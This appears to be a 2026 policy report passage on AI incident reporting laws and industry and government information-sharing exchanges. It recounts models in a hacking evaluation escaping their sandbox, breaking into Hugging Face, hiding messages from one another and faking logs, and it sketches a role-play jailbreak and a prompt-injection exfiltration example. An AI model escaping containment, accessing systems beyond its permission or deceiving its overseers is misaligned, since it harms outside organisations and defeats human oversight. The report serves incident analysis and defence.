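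The Cyber Resilience Act uses the same two early steps. For an exploited vulnerability, the final report is due 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available, because a full description is more dangerous before then. For other severe incidents, it is due a month after the 72-hour notice. The code of practice calls for an update at least every four weeks until a serious incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

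The American AI laws do not require developers to file a fuller follow-up report after an incident. In New York, a developer may amend its first report when it learns more, but this is optional. CIRCIA, by contrast, would require supplemental reports when a company has important new information. California requires a single report within 15 days, which is too long for a warning and often too short to find the root cause. New York's act lets its new office consider requiring further information after an incident, which could lead to follow-up reports there. From 2028, the office must also give the governor and legislators an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, in anonymous and aggregated form.

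### Who told whom in July 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models involved all three of the Forum's activities. The main intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July. The dates below come mainly from the two companies' statements and OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

| Date | Who told whom | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| 6 July | OpenAI told JFrog, a software maker, about a flaw in its product that the models had exploited inside OpenAI | Voluntary sharing |
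| By 16 July | Hugging Face told law enforcement about the intrusion | Incident report, probably voluntary |
| 16 July | Hugging Face told the public, and advised users to replace access tokens and check their accounts | Response and voluntary sharing |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data | Response |
| 20 July | OpenAI told Hugging Face about credentials it had found, and the two compared evidence | Response, by sharing indicators |
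| 20 July | OpenAI told Hugging Face that its models were probably involved | Response |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public | Voluntary sharing |
| July onwards | OpenAI told the owners of other affected services, and told JFrog about further flaws | Response and voluntary sharing |
| By late July | OpenAI communicated with law enforcement and other authorities | Unclear: a report or voluntary sharing |
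| By 28 July | Hugging Face published a full report, with contributions from OpenAI | Voluntary sharing |
| 26 August | OpenAI published its technical report; METR and Redwood Research published a separate one | Voluntary sharing |

On 17 July OpenAI asked, as a worried customer, about an intrusion that its own models had carried out. The connection emerged three days later, when OpenAI and Hugging Face compared their findings. OpenAI's responders had found Hugging Face credentials among files that the models had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials, and that its investigation had also turned up the same storage account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers. This incident response consisted of two companies sharing indicators. An authority that received a separate report from each company might have made the same match,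 but only if both reports contained the indicators and somebody compared them.

The contacts with authorities are the hardest to classify, because a formal notice and an informal briefing would fall under different headings in the Forum's scheme. Hugging Face mentioned its report to law enforcement in one sentence. OpenAI's contact is known from a spokesperson's remark to Bloomberg, as reported in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

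When JFrog was notified in July, the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties did not yet apply. Since September, a company that sells software like JFrog's in the EU has had to warn authorities within 24 hours of learning that a vulnerability has been exploited. But the act counts a vulnerability as exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a "malicious actor" has used it without the system owner's permission. A model that exploits a vulnerability while looking for the answers to a test may not count as a malicious actor, so the company might not have to report the vulnerability.

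### Why California did not require a report

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The law excludes tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, so the exclusion does not cover its evaluation, although KQED reports that the law expressly excludes evaluations of this kind.

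The rest of the definition is harder to meet. Neither company reported any death or injury, and the damage was far below $1 billion. That leaves the fourth description, which covers deception of the developer. Mission Local, citing METR, reports that the models left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. A lawyer could call this deception, but would still have to show that it materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. New York's definition has the same wording, so a similar incident in 2027 might not have to be reported there either.

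A shorter deadline would have made little difference after 20 July. If SB 53 had applied and its deadline had been counted from that day, OpenAI would have had until 4 August. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 23 July. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and everyone else on 21 July, before either deadline.

The long delay came earlier, inside OpenAI. In late May one of its teams noticed agents communicating with one another and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to the hacking test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal system. They repaired the system, and the tests resumed two days later. The leaders handling that incident did not know how significant the agents' communication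 was. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

When a reporting deadline runs from the time a company knows of a problem, it is hard to decide whether one team's knowledge counts as the company's. If it does, the deadline could start running before anyone with the authority to report has heard of the problem, but if it doesn't, a company with poor internal communication gets more time. New York's "reasonable belief" test at least prevents a developer from postponing the deadline by refusing to reach a formal conclusion.

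Voluntary disclosure also allowed OpenAI to influence which questions outsiders would answer. METR and Redwood Research examined the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the signs in May. At OpenAI's request, they agreed not to investigate how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had handled the incident. Their report is valuable evidence about the models but contains little about the company's delay. California's attorney general has opened an investigation that could provide more information about that delay.

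### The argument about short deadlines

The Forum warns that lawmakers often set short deadlines as though a company had already found the root cause and measured the damage. It says this leads to premature, unreliable reports or puts unrealistic burdens on the people who write them. The warning is reasonable, but it applies to few of the rules above. California and New York require four things: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. NIS2's early warning requires even less. A company can honestly provide this information while its investigation continues, if it marks what it does not yet know.

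In July, Hugging Face and OpenAI both published early and later corrected or expanded what they had written. Hugging Face's first notice suggested that the attacker had used either a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight one, but neither was right. On 21 July OpenAI described one of the models as "pre-release", and a week later it explained that it had never meant to release that model. OpenAI also wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but according to the August report, the alert on 19 July concerned separate activity on OpenAI's own systems, and staff saw no connection to Hugging Face until the next day.

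The first accounts were unreliable about who was responsible and how the companies had found out, but they were right about what mattered most to users, who needed to replace their tokens whoever the attacker was. If Hugging Face had waited until it could name the model, its users would have learned of the attack later, and OpenAI would have had no public account to compare with its own findings.

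The slower deadlines also look achievable, at least for companies of this size. The Hugging Face report that Fortune (2026) describes was 23 pages long and came out within two weeks of the first notice. OpenAI published its technical report 37 days after connecting its models to the break-in, while a company on NIS2's timetable would have had about 34 days. A smaller operator without outside investigators might struggle, but NIS2 allows a progress report while an incident continues.

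A stronger objection to short deadlines is that someone must first decide whether an incident qualifies. Even if the form is short, judging whether a model's deception has "materially increased" the risk of a catastrophe takes analysis. Broad definitions avoid some of that work but create more reports. Companies commenting on CISA's draft rule complained that it would flood the agency with low-impact incidents and collect sensitive details from victims, according to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity On Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026).

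The Forum likewise wants narrow definitions, tied to concrete thresholds or harms and written with input from the companies that will have to report. Its members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) are among the main ones. The Forum also runs its own voluntary exchange and takes no part in mandatory reporting. Its interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but California already has a narrow definition, and the result so far is too little reporting. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The public cannot easily check, because reports under the law are exempt from public records requests, according to the text at Counsel Stack.

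OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes from the proposal, which would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face incident closely fits that description. However, the quoted passage covers monitoring and security but not reporting, so lawmakers would still have to decide what a developer must report and when.

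### Near misses

A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not, either because somebody prevented it or by luck. The signs that OpenAI's staff saw in May and June were near misses for Hugging Face, though some already involved breaches of OpenAI's own controls. The Forum prefers to handle such events through voluntary exchanges, partly because it worries that companies forced to report every anomaly would overwhelm the authority and become reluctant to share early warnings with anyone.

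NIS2 offers a way to reduce that reluctance. Operators can voluntarily report near misses to the national response team without taking on any extra obligations as a result. An authority therefore receives an early warning without turning it into a case against the sender. This still depends on staff recognising a near miss and passing it on, which is where OpenAI's process failed.

A voluntary system also cannot show how common near misses are. The day before it admitted its role in the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. Anthropic announced in July that its models had left their test environments and entered three outside organisations. Meta later disclosed unauthorised access by its systems. KQED points out that other developers may have had incidents they have not reported. Mission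 Local notes that Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, an incident the company had not disclosed.

The quarterly summaries of internal risk could provide a better count if states asked developers to list near misses in them. New York's act does not require this, but it lets the new office consider additional reporting requirements from January.

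## Exchanges run by AI companies and industry groups

Staff who notice a near miss can warn other companies only if they know whom to contact and what they may say. Industry groups have tried several solutions. The Frontier Model Forum runs a private exchange among six large developers. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected companies early access to a powerful model, and since May 2026 they have generally been free to share what they find with it. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Nvidia, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, has proposed an exchange that almost any organisation could join. Telecom operators have set up their own exchange.

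### The Frontier Model Forum's private exchange

The Forum's exchange grew out of informal briefings. After Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on the misuse of its models, the Forum helped notify researchers at other member companies. It also worked with the companies' experts and lawyers for about a year to settle the scope of a formal agreement, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. All the members signed the agreement in March 2025. The six participating companies are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

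They may share information that fits one of the Forum's three categories: flaws in frontier models, threats to those models, and capabilities of concern. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine purposes for which a recipient may use it:

- detecting threats, for example by compiling indicators and profiling attackers;
- making models safer during development, for example by generating training data that closes a known safety gap;
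- preparing incident response plans;
- evaluating models for safety and security risks;
- improving safeguards against known attack methods;
- safety research;
- writing internal policies and compliance procedures on safety and security;
- monitoring for misuse, unauthorised access and anomalous behaviour;
- finding and repairing vulnerabilities in the company's own systems.

Nearly all of these uses help the recipient protect its own models and systems. The list does not include warning customers or companies outside the exchange, or building a better product. Excluding product development helps protect the sender's intellectual property. If one member explains how its model came to write working malware, another may test its own models the same way but may not use the details to improve its coding assistant.

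That limit is hard to enforce, because researchers who have read about a rival's methods can't forget them when they start on the next product. Companies therefore have reason to be more cautious about sharing information on a capability of concern than on a jailbreak, since the capability may show how far ahead a model is.

The exchange also has to comply with antitrust law, which restricts coordination between competitors. The Forum describes its protections only in general terms, as legal and technical arrangements for exchanging information confidentially. The limits on content and use presumably contribute much to compliance, since they give the companies little occasion to discuss prices or release dates.

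The members' response to *adversarial distillation* shows how much antitrust worries restrict them. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and US developers accuse Chinese competitors of doing it on a large scale, in breach of the developers' terms of service. In April, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to help detect it. One company may see only a few odd accounts, but several together could recognise the same network addresses or patterns of behaviour. They could also compare *hashes* of prompts, short fingerprints that match when two prompts are identical but do not reveal the text.

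Yet the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, told Congress that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* cites this testimony in support of changing the law. Its authors gave input on the bill, but the testimony comes from the person who runs the exchange.

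The narrow scope also means that ISACs and other existing channels handle more general threats. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) argued that building on such channels would be faster than setting up new institutions. Lawyers can also approve a narrow scope in advance more easily, which helps a researcher who wants to warn a rival the same day.

### Illustration: how a jailbreak report could travel

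The companies, figures and dates in this example are invented, and the Forum has not described its own procedure in such detail.

Testers at company A find that their model will write working exploits if they ask it to play the author of a security textbook and then request the "exercises" one at a time. The method works in 7 of 20 attempts. The testers suspect that other companies' models have the same weakness. They write a report with the wording of their prompts, the model's version and the success rate, but leave out how company A trains its models. A lawyer confirms that the report concerns a flaw in a frontier model and contains no commercial plans.

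On Wednesday the report reaches the safeguards team at company B. The exact wording fails on the company's model, but a version about a training course works in 4 of 20 attempts. The team generates several hundred variations and uses them to train the classifier that screens requests. It also tests the classifier on ordinary coding questions, because refusing everything about security teaching would shut out students and defenders. The first version blocks too many harmless requests, and correcting it takes more than a week.

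Company B switches on the new classifier 16 days after the discovery. It adds the prompts to the tests its future models must pass and tells company A about the training-course version. Company A then finds that its own fix doesn't stop that version.

An exchange can let company B hear about the problem sooner, and company A also benefits because company B sends something back. No exchange can do much to shorten the work of reproducing the jailbreak and adjusting the filter, which took most of the 16 days.

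In the Fable 5 case, Amazon and Anthropic both belonged to the Forum, but it is unclear whether Amazon used the Forum's channel to report the jailbreak its researchers had found. A private channel could have carried the technical details but not settled the dispute over how serious the jailbreak was.

### What the Forum says about its first year

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had shared information of the kinds the agreement covers. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* mentions security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum also used the exchange to develop guidance and test datasets for *dual-use prompts* (requests that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose) about biology or hacking. In May it said the shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements"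 at member companies.

These statements are good evidence that the exchange operates, but they give little basis for judging how well it works. They don't include the number of reports, the time a report takes to reach another company or produce a fix, or an example of a safeguard that changed as a result. Outsiders can't tell whether all six companies contribute or one or two supply most of the material. The Forum has good reason to keep a jailbreak secret while it still works, but it could publish the number of reports in each category and the median time to a fix without helping attackers.

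The Forum has also been slow to include others. In February it planned to pilot sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, and in May it was still working on this. Its *Publications* page lists no announcement of the pilot through the end of July. Just Security noted in August that the Forum's members did not include SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, or any startup or smaller company.

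### Project Glasswing's sharing terms

Glasswing began as a way to distribute a tool and only later included sharing findings. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that selected organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, could use its unreleased Mythos Preview model for defence. A partner that searches its own software with such a model may learn things that others need to know, such as a flaw in an open-source library that thousands of companies use.

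The agreements under which partners received the model initially included confidentiality protections. Anthropic says partners asked for these because they wanted assurances before sharing sensitive findings and feared becoming targets for attackers. Both concerns are reasonable, since attackers could use a list of participants to identify companies that probably hold details of unpatched vulnerabilities, and a company that reveals 50 flaws in its own product shows where it is weak.

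But confidentiality also kept useful findings from companies outside the programme that might be running the same vulnerable code. In mid-May, about five weeks after the launch, Anthropic began telling partners that they could generally disclose their involvement and decide whether to share findings, best practices, tools or code. *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Babu, 2026) reports that partners may share with security teams at other companies, industry bodies, regulators, government agencies, open-source maintainers, the media or the public. They must still follow the norms of responsible disclosure, which usually means telling the software's maker first and giving it time to prepare a fix.

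The new terms allow partners to share findings but do not require it. A partner may still keep a finding to itself because writing a useful report would take engineers away from fixing its own systems. Whether partners share more than before is unknown.

Anthropic chooses the partners and writes the agreements, so it could change the terms quickly, whereas six rivals would have had to negotiate any change. But a company's access to early warnings then depends on one supplier's judgement. OpenAI has a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. The company also released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of trusted partners, at the US government's request.

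### SAFE: a proposal for an open exchange

The break-in at Hugging Face prompted a more open approach. In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, SpaceX, IBM and other companies launched the Open Secure AI Alliance to build and share open-source security tools. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not take part in the launch, according to The Verge's *Nvidia, Microsoft launch open AI security alliance*. On 4 August the alliance published a draft plan for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), written by contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members.

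SAFE would mainly carry reports of AI agents that cause harm or come close to it. Members would report certain near misses and any case in which an AI system gets into another organisation's systems without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) quotes the draft as saying that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". A developer would therefore have to report a break-in even if its model had mistaken a real network for a simulation. This would close the gap that the Hugging Face break-in exposed in the incident-reporting laws.

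Members would tell affected organisations as soon as possible, and customers within 72 hours of a credible data exposure. They would send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. Where appropriate, they would publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days, and they would provide an update on repairs within 90. They would also have to preserve the evidence, including the prompts, the record of the agent's actions, and the agent's credentials and permissions. Justin Boitano, a vice-president at Nvidia, compared the software that surrounds an agent and logs its actions to an aircraft's flight recorder.

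The exchange's analysts would look for failures that recur across companies and recommend ways to prevent them. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) suggests that SAFE could also publish tests, detection rules and secure configurations for anyone to reuse. Muncaster's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (2026) quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who expects near misses to be the most valuable material because an agent that probes a boundary and fails never makes the news. Krell adds that the usual process for vulnerabilities doesn't fit such cases, since there is no patch to issue and no CVE number to publish.

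The draft's main weakness is that it offers no *safe harbour*, meaning legal protection for companies that report. A regulator or someone suing the company could use its detailed account of an agent's break-in against it. SAFE is modelled on NASA's confidential system for reporting aviation incidents, but the US aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people promptly report to that system. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios there had been "very little pushback". However, Nvidia helped to write the proposal, and companies that test the most capable models probably have more to lose than Nvidia by reporting.

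SAFE does not appear to be running yet. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* presents it as a current request for comments. The software company GitLab joined the alliance in October, and its *Building AI security in the open* (2026) does not mention a working exchange. Cybersecurity Dive noted in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were not members, although their models had caused the incidents that prompted the proposal.

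OpenAI has since adopted its own system for telling the public about such behaviour. In September it described six more cases, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. In two of them, models had used a public software repository or file-hosting site to share information with one another. Any employee can propose a case for disclosure, but technical staff decide whether to publish it. Other developers can learn from these reports, but an exchange could also compare the underlying evidence with incidents at other companies, and its rules would give members less choice about which cases to report.

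### C2 ISAC: the telecom operators' exchange

In May 2026, eight US communications companies founded a non-profit exchange, the Communications Cybersecurity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (C2 ISAC). The founders are AT&T, Charter, Comcast, Cox, Lumen, T-Mobile, Verizon and Zayo. Their technical experts are meant to exchange threat intelligence and defensive methods directly. *US Comms Giants Unite for New Cyber Initiative* (McCann, 2026) reports that the companies' chief information security officers make up the first board. The executive director, Valerie Moon, has held leadership roles at CISA and the FBI.

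The industry already exchanged information with government agencies through a centre founded in 1984 and commonly known as COMM-ISAC. C2 ISAC is an additional body that the companies run themselves and that deals only with cybersecurity. McCann links the timing of its creation to AI, which helps attackers automate reconnaissance and exploit vulnerabilities sooner.

In a campaign like GTG-20006's, C2 ISAC's members might see the network traffic while the Forum's members see the prompts. No frontier AI developer is among C2 ISAC's founders. Someone would have to pass information between the exchanges to connect the two sets of evidence, but the Forum's nine permitted uses do not obviously allow members to pass on information they received from other members.

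### Closed and open exchanges compared

| | Frontier Model Forum | Project Glasswing | SAFE (proposed) | C2 ISAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of trust | An agreement among six companies that limits how they use information | Agreements with Anthropic, which selects the partners | Confidential reports and neutral governance, but no safe harbour | Eight founders, with their security chiefs on the board |
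| Speed | No published figures | Partners decide when to share | Four business days for a first report to the exchange | No published figures |
| Reach | Six developers | Partners, and since May anyone they choose to tell | Developers, operators, cloud companies, researchers and others | Eight communications companies at launch |
| Smaller AI developers | Excluded so far | Depend on Anthropic's selection or a partner's goodwill | Could take part | Outside its purpose |

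A closed exchange is better for sharing a jailbreak that still works, because the risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. An open exchange is more useful for lessons about containment. Once a company has closed an unguarded route from a test environment to the internet, it can describe the mistake without giving attackers much help, and any organisation that runs agents can check for the same problem.

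None of the four has published evidence of how quickly it shares information. Some of the quickest sharing in 2026 happened without an exchange, when OpenAI and Hugging Face compared evidence on 20 July and identified the source of the break-in the same day. They already had a business relationship and a reason to talk. An exchange is most likely to save time for companies that have neither, because it can tell them whom to contact and what they may send.

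This makes it harmful to exclude smaller developers, because they have fewer contacts at other companies and fewer lawyers to approve a message to a competitor. Outside researchers have a similar problem. AI Frontiers reports that they have had to rely on personal contacts to alert the right teams to jailbreaks.

The companies that most need the warnings may also be outside the Forum. SpaceXAI, for example, is not a member, and its Grok 4.5 was the weakest model in FAR.AI's tests. A jailbreak that all six Forum members have blocked could therefore keep working on a model that many people use. SpaceX helped launch the Open Secure AI Alliance, but SAFE's draft focuses on incidents involving agents, so it may not cover a jailbreak that nobody has yet used in an attack.

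The Forum's members have some reason to be cautious about newcomers, because one with poor security could leak their reports, and one that contributes nothing would benefit from the others' work. The Forum could reduce the risk of leaks by having its staff try a jailbreak on a non-member's model, with the developer's permission. The staff could then tell the developer whether it worked and what kind of safeguard would help, without sending the prompt.

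## Exchanges run by government

Small AI developers that haven't been admitted to an industry exchange can still report AI threats to the government, as can hospitals, banks and individual researchers. In the United States, these voluntary reports usually go to CISA. CISA also runs an automated exchange of indicators and, since July 2026, has helped run a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI finds.

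### What CISA does with a report

CISA set out its procedure in the January 2025 playbook, which also contains the checklist for voluntary reports. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) describes the playbook as guidance for AI providers, developers and adopters. These groups send their information through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, CISA's standing partnership with companies and other governments. The playbook draws on two tabletop exercises in 2024, in which about 150 participants talked through their responses to invented AI incidents.

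Suppose a hospital reports that instructions hidden in a referral letter made its AI assistant send patient records to an outside address. The report would go through five steps:

1. *Aggregate and validate.* CISA's analysts compare the report with others they hold and check that the evidence supports it. Two clinics may have reported the same address.
2. *Strip victim identities.* They remove the hospital's name and anything that would reveal it.
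3. *Enrich.* They add what other sources know, for example that a criminal group rented the address last month.
4. *Act.* CISA works with partners on defensive measures. The assistant's developer might change how the product treats text in attachments, and a hosting company might close the address.
5. *Pass on.* CISA sends the result to others who may face the same attack, with a label that states how far they may share it.

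CISA moves to what the playbook calls "enhanced coordination" when a threat is serious or widespread enough that partners need to plan a joint response. Most reports require only a notice that each recipient acts on separately.

CISA has to look for matches before it removes details from a report to protect a victim, because the recipients may be unable to find those matches afterward. OpenAI and Hugging Face, for example, traced the July break-in by comparing stolen credentials and the name of a server, which an analyst might have removed.

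The procedure also needs experienced staff, and CISA has lost many. An industry source in Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) describes the agency as "at the table, not in the game" during the White House's planning on AI security. The administration had also ended the framework, dating from 2006, under which CISA met infrastructure companies. *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CISA announced a replacement, ANCHOR-CI, in the summer of 2026. The playbook is good evidence of what CISA intends to do with a report, but there seem to be no public figures on how many AI reports the agency has handled or how quickly.

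### The record of Automated Indicator Sharing

There is better evidence about an older CISA exchange, Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), which began in 2016. AIS is free, uses the STIX format, and lets participants' computers send indicators to CISA and receive other participants' indicators soon afterwards. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, the department's internal watchdog, has audited AIS several times.

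Early audits found that participation and the volume of information shared rose up to 2020, but auditors reported in 2022 that most of the information lacked the context decision makers needed to act. An internet address alone, for example, gives a defender little basis for deciding whether to block it.

The inspector general's 2024 audit found that AIS shrank from 304 participants in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and that the number of indicators shared fell by 93% over the same period. Much of the fall occurred because one federal agency stopped contributing over security concerns about moving its data into the system. CISA also had no strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors.

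According to a September 2025 audit, volume recovered in 2023 and 2024, but a few contributors supplied most of it. The auditors also found that CISA had not decided what would happen to AIS if the 2015 Act, the law behind it, expired. Congress has since renewed the Act only for short periods. In November 2026, CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reported that the Act was due to expire again in December.

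None of these counts measures how many attacks AIS helped to stop, so the 93% fall may have harmed defenders much less than it suggests. If most of the lost indicators had no context, few people would have missed them. The audits are more useful for showing how such an exchange fails. It can gain members who only receive information, and it can come to depend on one or two senders without planning for their departure.

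### Gold Eagle

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the creation of a government clearinghouse for vulnerabilities. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury secretary 30 days to form it in consultation with the national cyber director, the NSA and CISA. The clearinghouse was to coordinate the search for flaws so that teams would not all scan the same code, find and validate flaws itself, decide which to fix first, and help distribute patches.

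The White House (2026) launched the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline. It said Gold Eagle had already begun to take in and rank vulnerabilities.

It is only partly clear who runs Gold Eagle. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* says the Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that the administration had not said which agency would oversee daily operations or how it would protect sensitive data. A CISA fact sheet of 14 August gave more detail on the technical side, where CISA has the largest role.

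The administration has not named the participating companies either, though Anthropic and the water industry's ISAC have said they will take part. In *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination*, WaterISAC says it will pass relevant findings on to its members, who may also apply to join Gold Eagle directly. Passing on these findings could matter more than the number of large companies involved, because a small water utility is unlikely to follow a federal vulnerability programme by itself.

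### How a report moves through VINCE

The Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE) is a web platform where the person who found a flaw, the software's maker and a neutral coordinator can discuss a case. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs VINCE and houses the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has handled such cases for decades.

Accounts differ on where Gold Eagle fits. In July, Cybersecurity Dive reported that anyone could submit a vulnerability through VINCE for Gold Eagle to assess. Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* adds that people may report anonymously, or leave contact details if they want to join the discussion with the software's maker. CISA's August fact sheet describes the reverse order for flaws found by AI. According to Jamison (2026), in *CISA Unveils Gold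 Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, Gold Eagle screens the reports first, and those that meet the requirements open a case in VINCE. People with conventional findings should keep using VINCE. The August version is probably the better guide because it is later and comes from the agency that handles the cases.

Gold Eagle's first job is to merge duplicate bug reports. If ten companies use the same model to scan the same open-source library, its volunteer maintainer may receive ten reports of the same bug, with different wording and proposed fixes. Software can compare the affected files and how each flaw works, then combine the reports into one case.

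Validation means showing that the flaw exists and that an attacker could use it. A model may report a flaw as dangerous when it is in code that no outsider can reach or in a function the program never calls. Officials told The Record that engineers from industry and government would then rank the confirmed flaws and work on fixes.

The last stage is *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, in which the coordinator privately tells the software's maker about the flaw and agrees on a publication date with them. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* aims to have the agency, the maker and the person who reported the flaw disclose it simultaneously, so that users receive clear instructions when attackers learn of the problem.

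Participation is voluntary at every stage. The executive order describes the clearinghouse as a "voluntary collaboration" with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Gold Eagle can't make a researcher report a flaw, make a company fix it or make a hospital install the patch. CISA can set patch deadlines for civilian federal agencies, but not for private companies. CISA has some leverage over a software maker that ignores a report, because its long-standing policy lets it publish the flaw after 45 days even if no patch exists. The threat of publication works better on a large vendor than on a volunteer who has no time to write the patch.

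The law firm Wiley points out in *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing* that companies should still report active incidents through the existing channels rather than through Gold Eagle.

### Doubts about Gold Eagle, and the replies

Cybersecurity Dive asked vulnerability specialists about the clearinghouse in August, a month after the launch. They were most critical of the plan to coordinate scanning. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, said this "only works on the people inside the tent", since outside researchers will scan what they like and report to whomever they like. She thought a more realistic goal was to stop federal agencies from duplicating one another's scans.

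Dan Lorenc, who heads the software security firm Chainguard, thought the worry about false reports was already somewhat dated, because organisations using Mythos and similar models had become much better at separating real flaws from invented ones. If Lorenc is right, duplicates and lack of time are now bigger problems than errors, which makes merging reports more valuable and validating them less so.

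The specialists were more hopeful about Gold Eagle as a source of advice on what to patch. The government knows which industries foreign spies and criminal gangs are targeting, and a software maker usually doesn't. An official could tell a maker that one of its 50 open flaws is in a product that a hostile state is studying, which no AI model could learn from the code. But the government would have to be willing to release that information, and a clearinghouse that only counts and sorts reports would not provide it.

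Capacity is a more serious problem. Moussouris said that CERT/CC could not afford enough analysts, so reports might wait for weeks or months. Paul Ruggiero of the Software Engineering Institute replied that VINCE would use automation and AI to analyse and rank reports before they reached CERT/CC's staff. That should shorten the initial wait, but a person must still persuade a software maker to act, and software makers also have limited resources. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management*, said that coordination "does not create the engineers, maintenance windows or vendor resources" needed to install fixes. Every security team Krell had worked with already had more fixes waiting than it could finish.

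A central store of unpatched flaws would also be valuable to a thief. Moussouris asked why anyone would hack more than a thousand separate projects and companies if one database held all their secrets. At the launch, officials said they were still building a system to distribute findings without leaks. They have since described the intake in some detail but have published little about how they protect the store. Deleting a flaw's technical details once most users have the patch would limit the damage from a theft, as would storing working exploits separately from the descriptions.

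Some also criticised the choice of the Treasury to lead the programme. Large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, so the department had early contact with people who were using it to find flaws. But Moussouris said the Treasury lacked both experience of coordinating vulnerabilities and the trust that researchers have in CERT/CC and CISA. Alex Stamos, the security chief at Corridor, wanted the government to restaff CISA and rebuild its relationships instead. He saw no need for a new programme when private companies were doing the job well. Similar programmes already included the Linux Foundation's Akrites, Chainguard's Athena, and Lightwell, from IBM and Red Hat.

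CISA answers in GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* that Gold Eagle supplements private and community efforts and does not replace them. That describes its powers fairly, but it does not settle which of four programmes a researcher should tell first. Stamos and Lorenc both work for companies that sell services in this field. Lorenc's company also runs one of the rival programmes, although Lorenc was among the more favourable commentators.

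As of December 2026, there appear to be no published figures for reports received, duplicates merged, flaws fixed or days saved. The latest substantial statement came on 28 October from Jay Gazlay, CISA's acting associate director for vulnerability management. In MeriTalk's *CISA Official*, Gazlay says the platform was preparing to handle hundreds of thousands of cases, with an AI system sorting them first. Moussouris had asked in August for a baseline against which to measure the clearinghouse, because otherwise nobody would know whether it had helped. Without one, even a large number of completed cases would be hard to interpret, since software makers would have learned of many of those flaws anyway.

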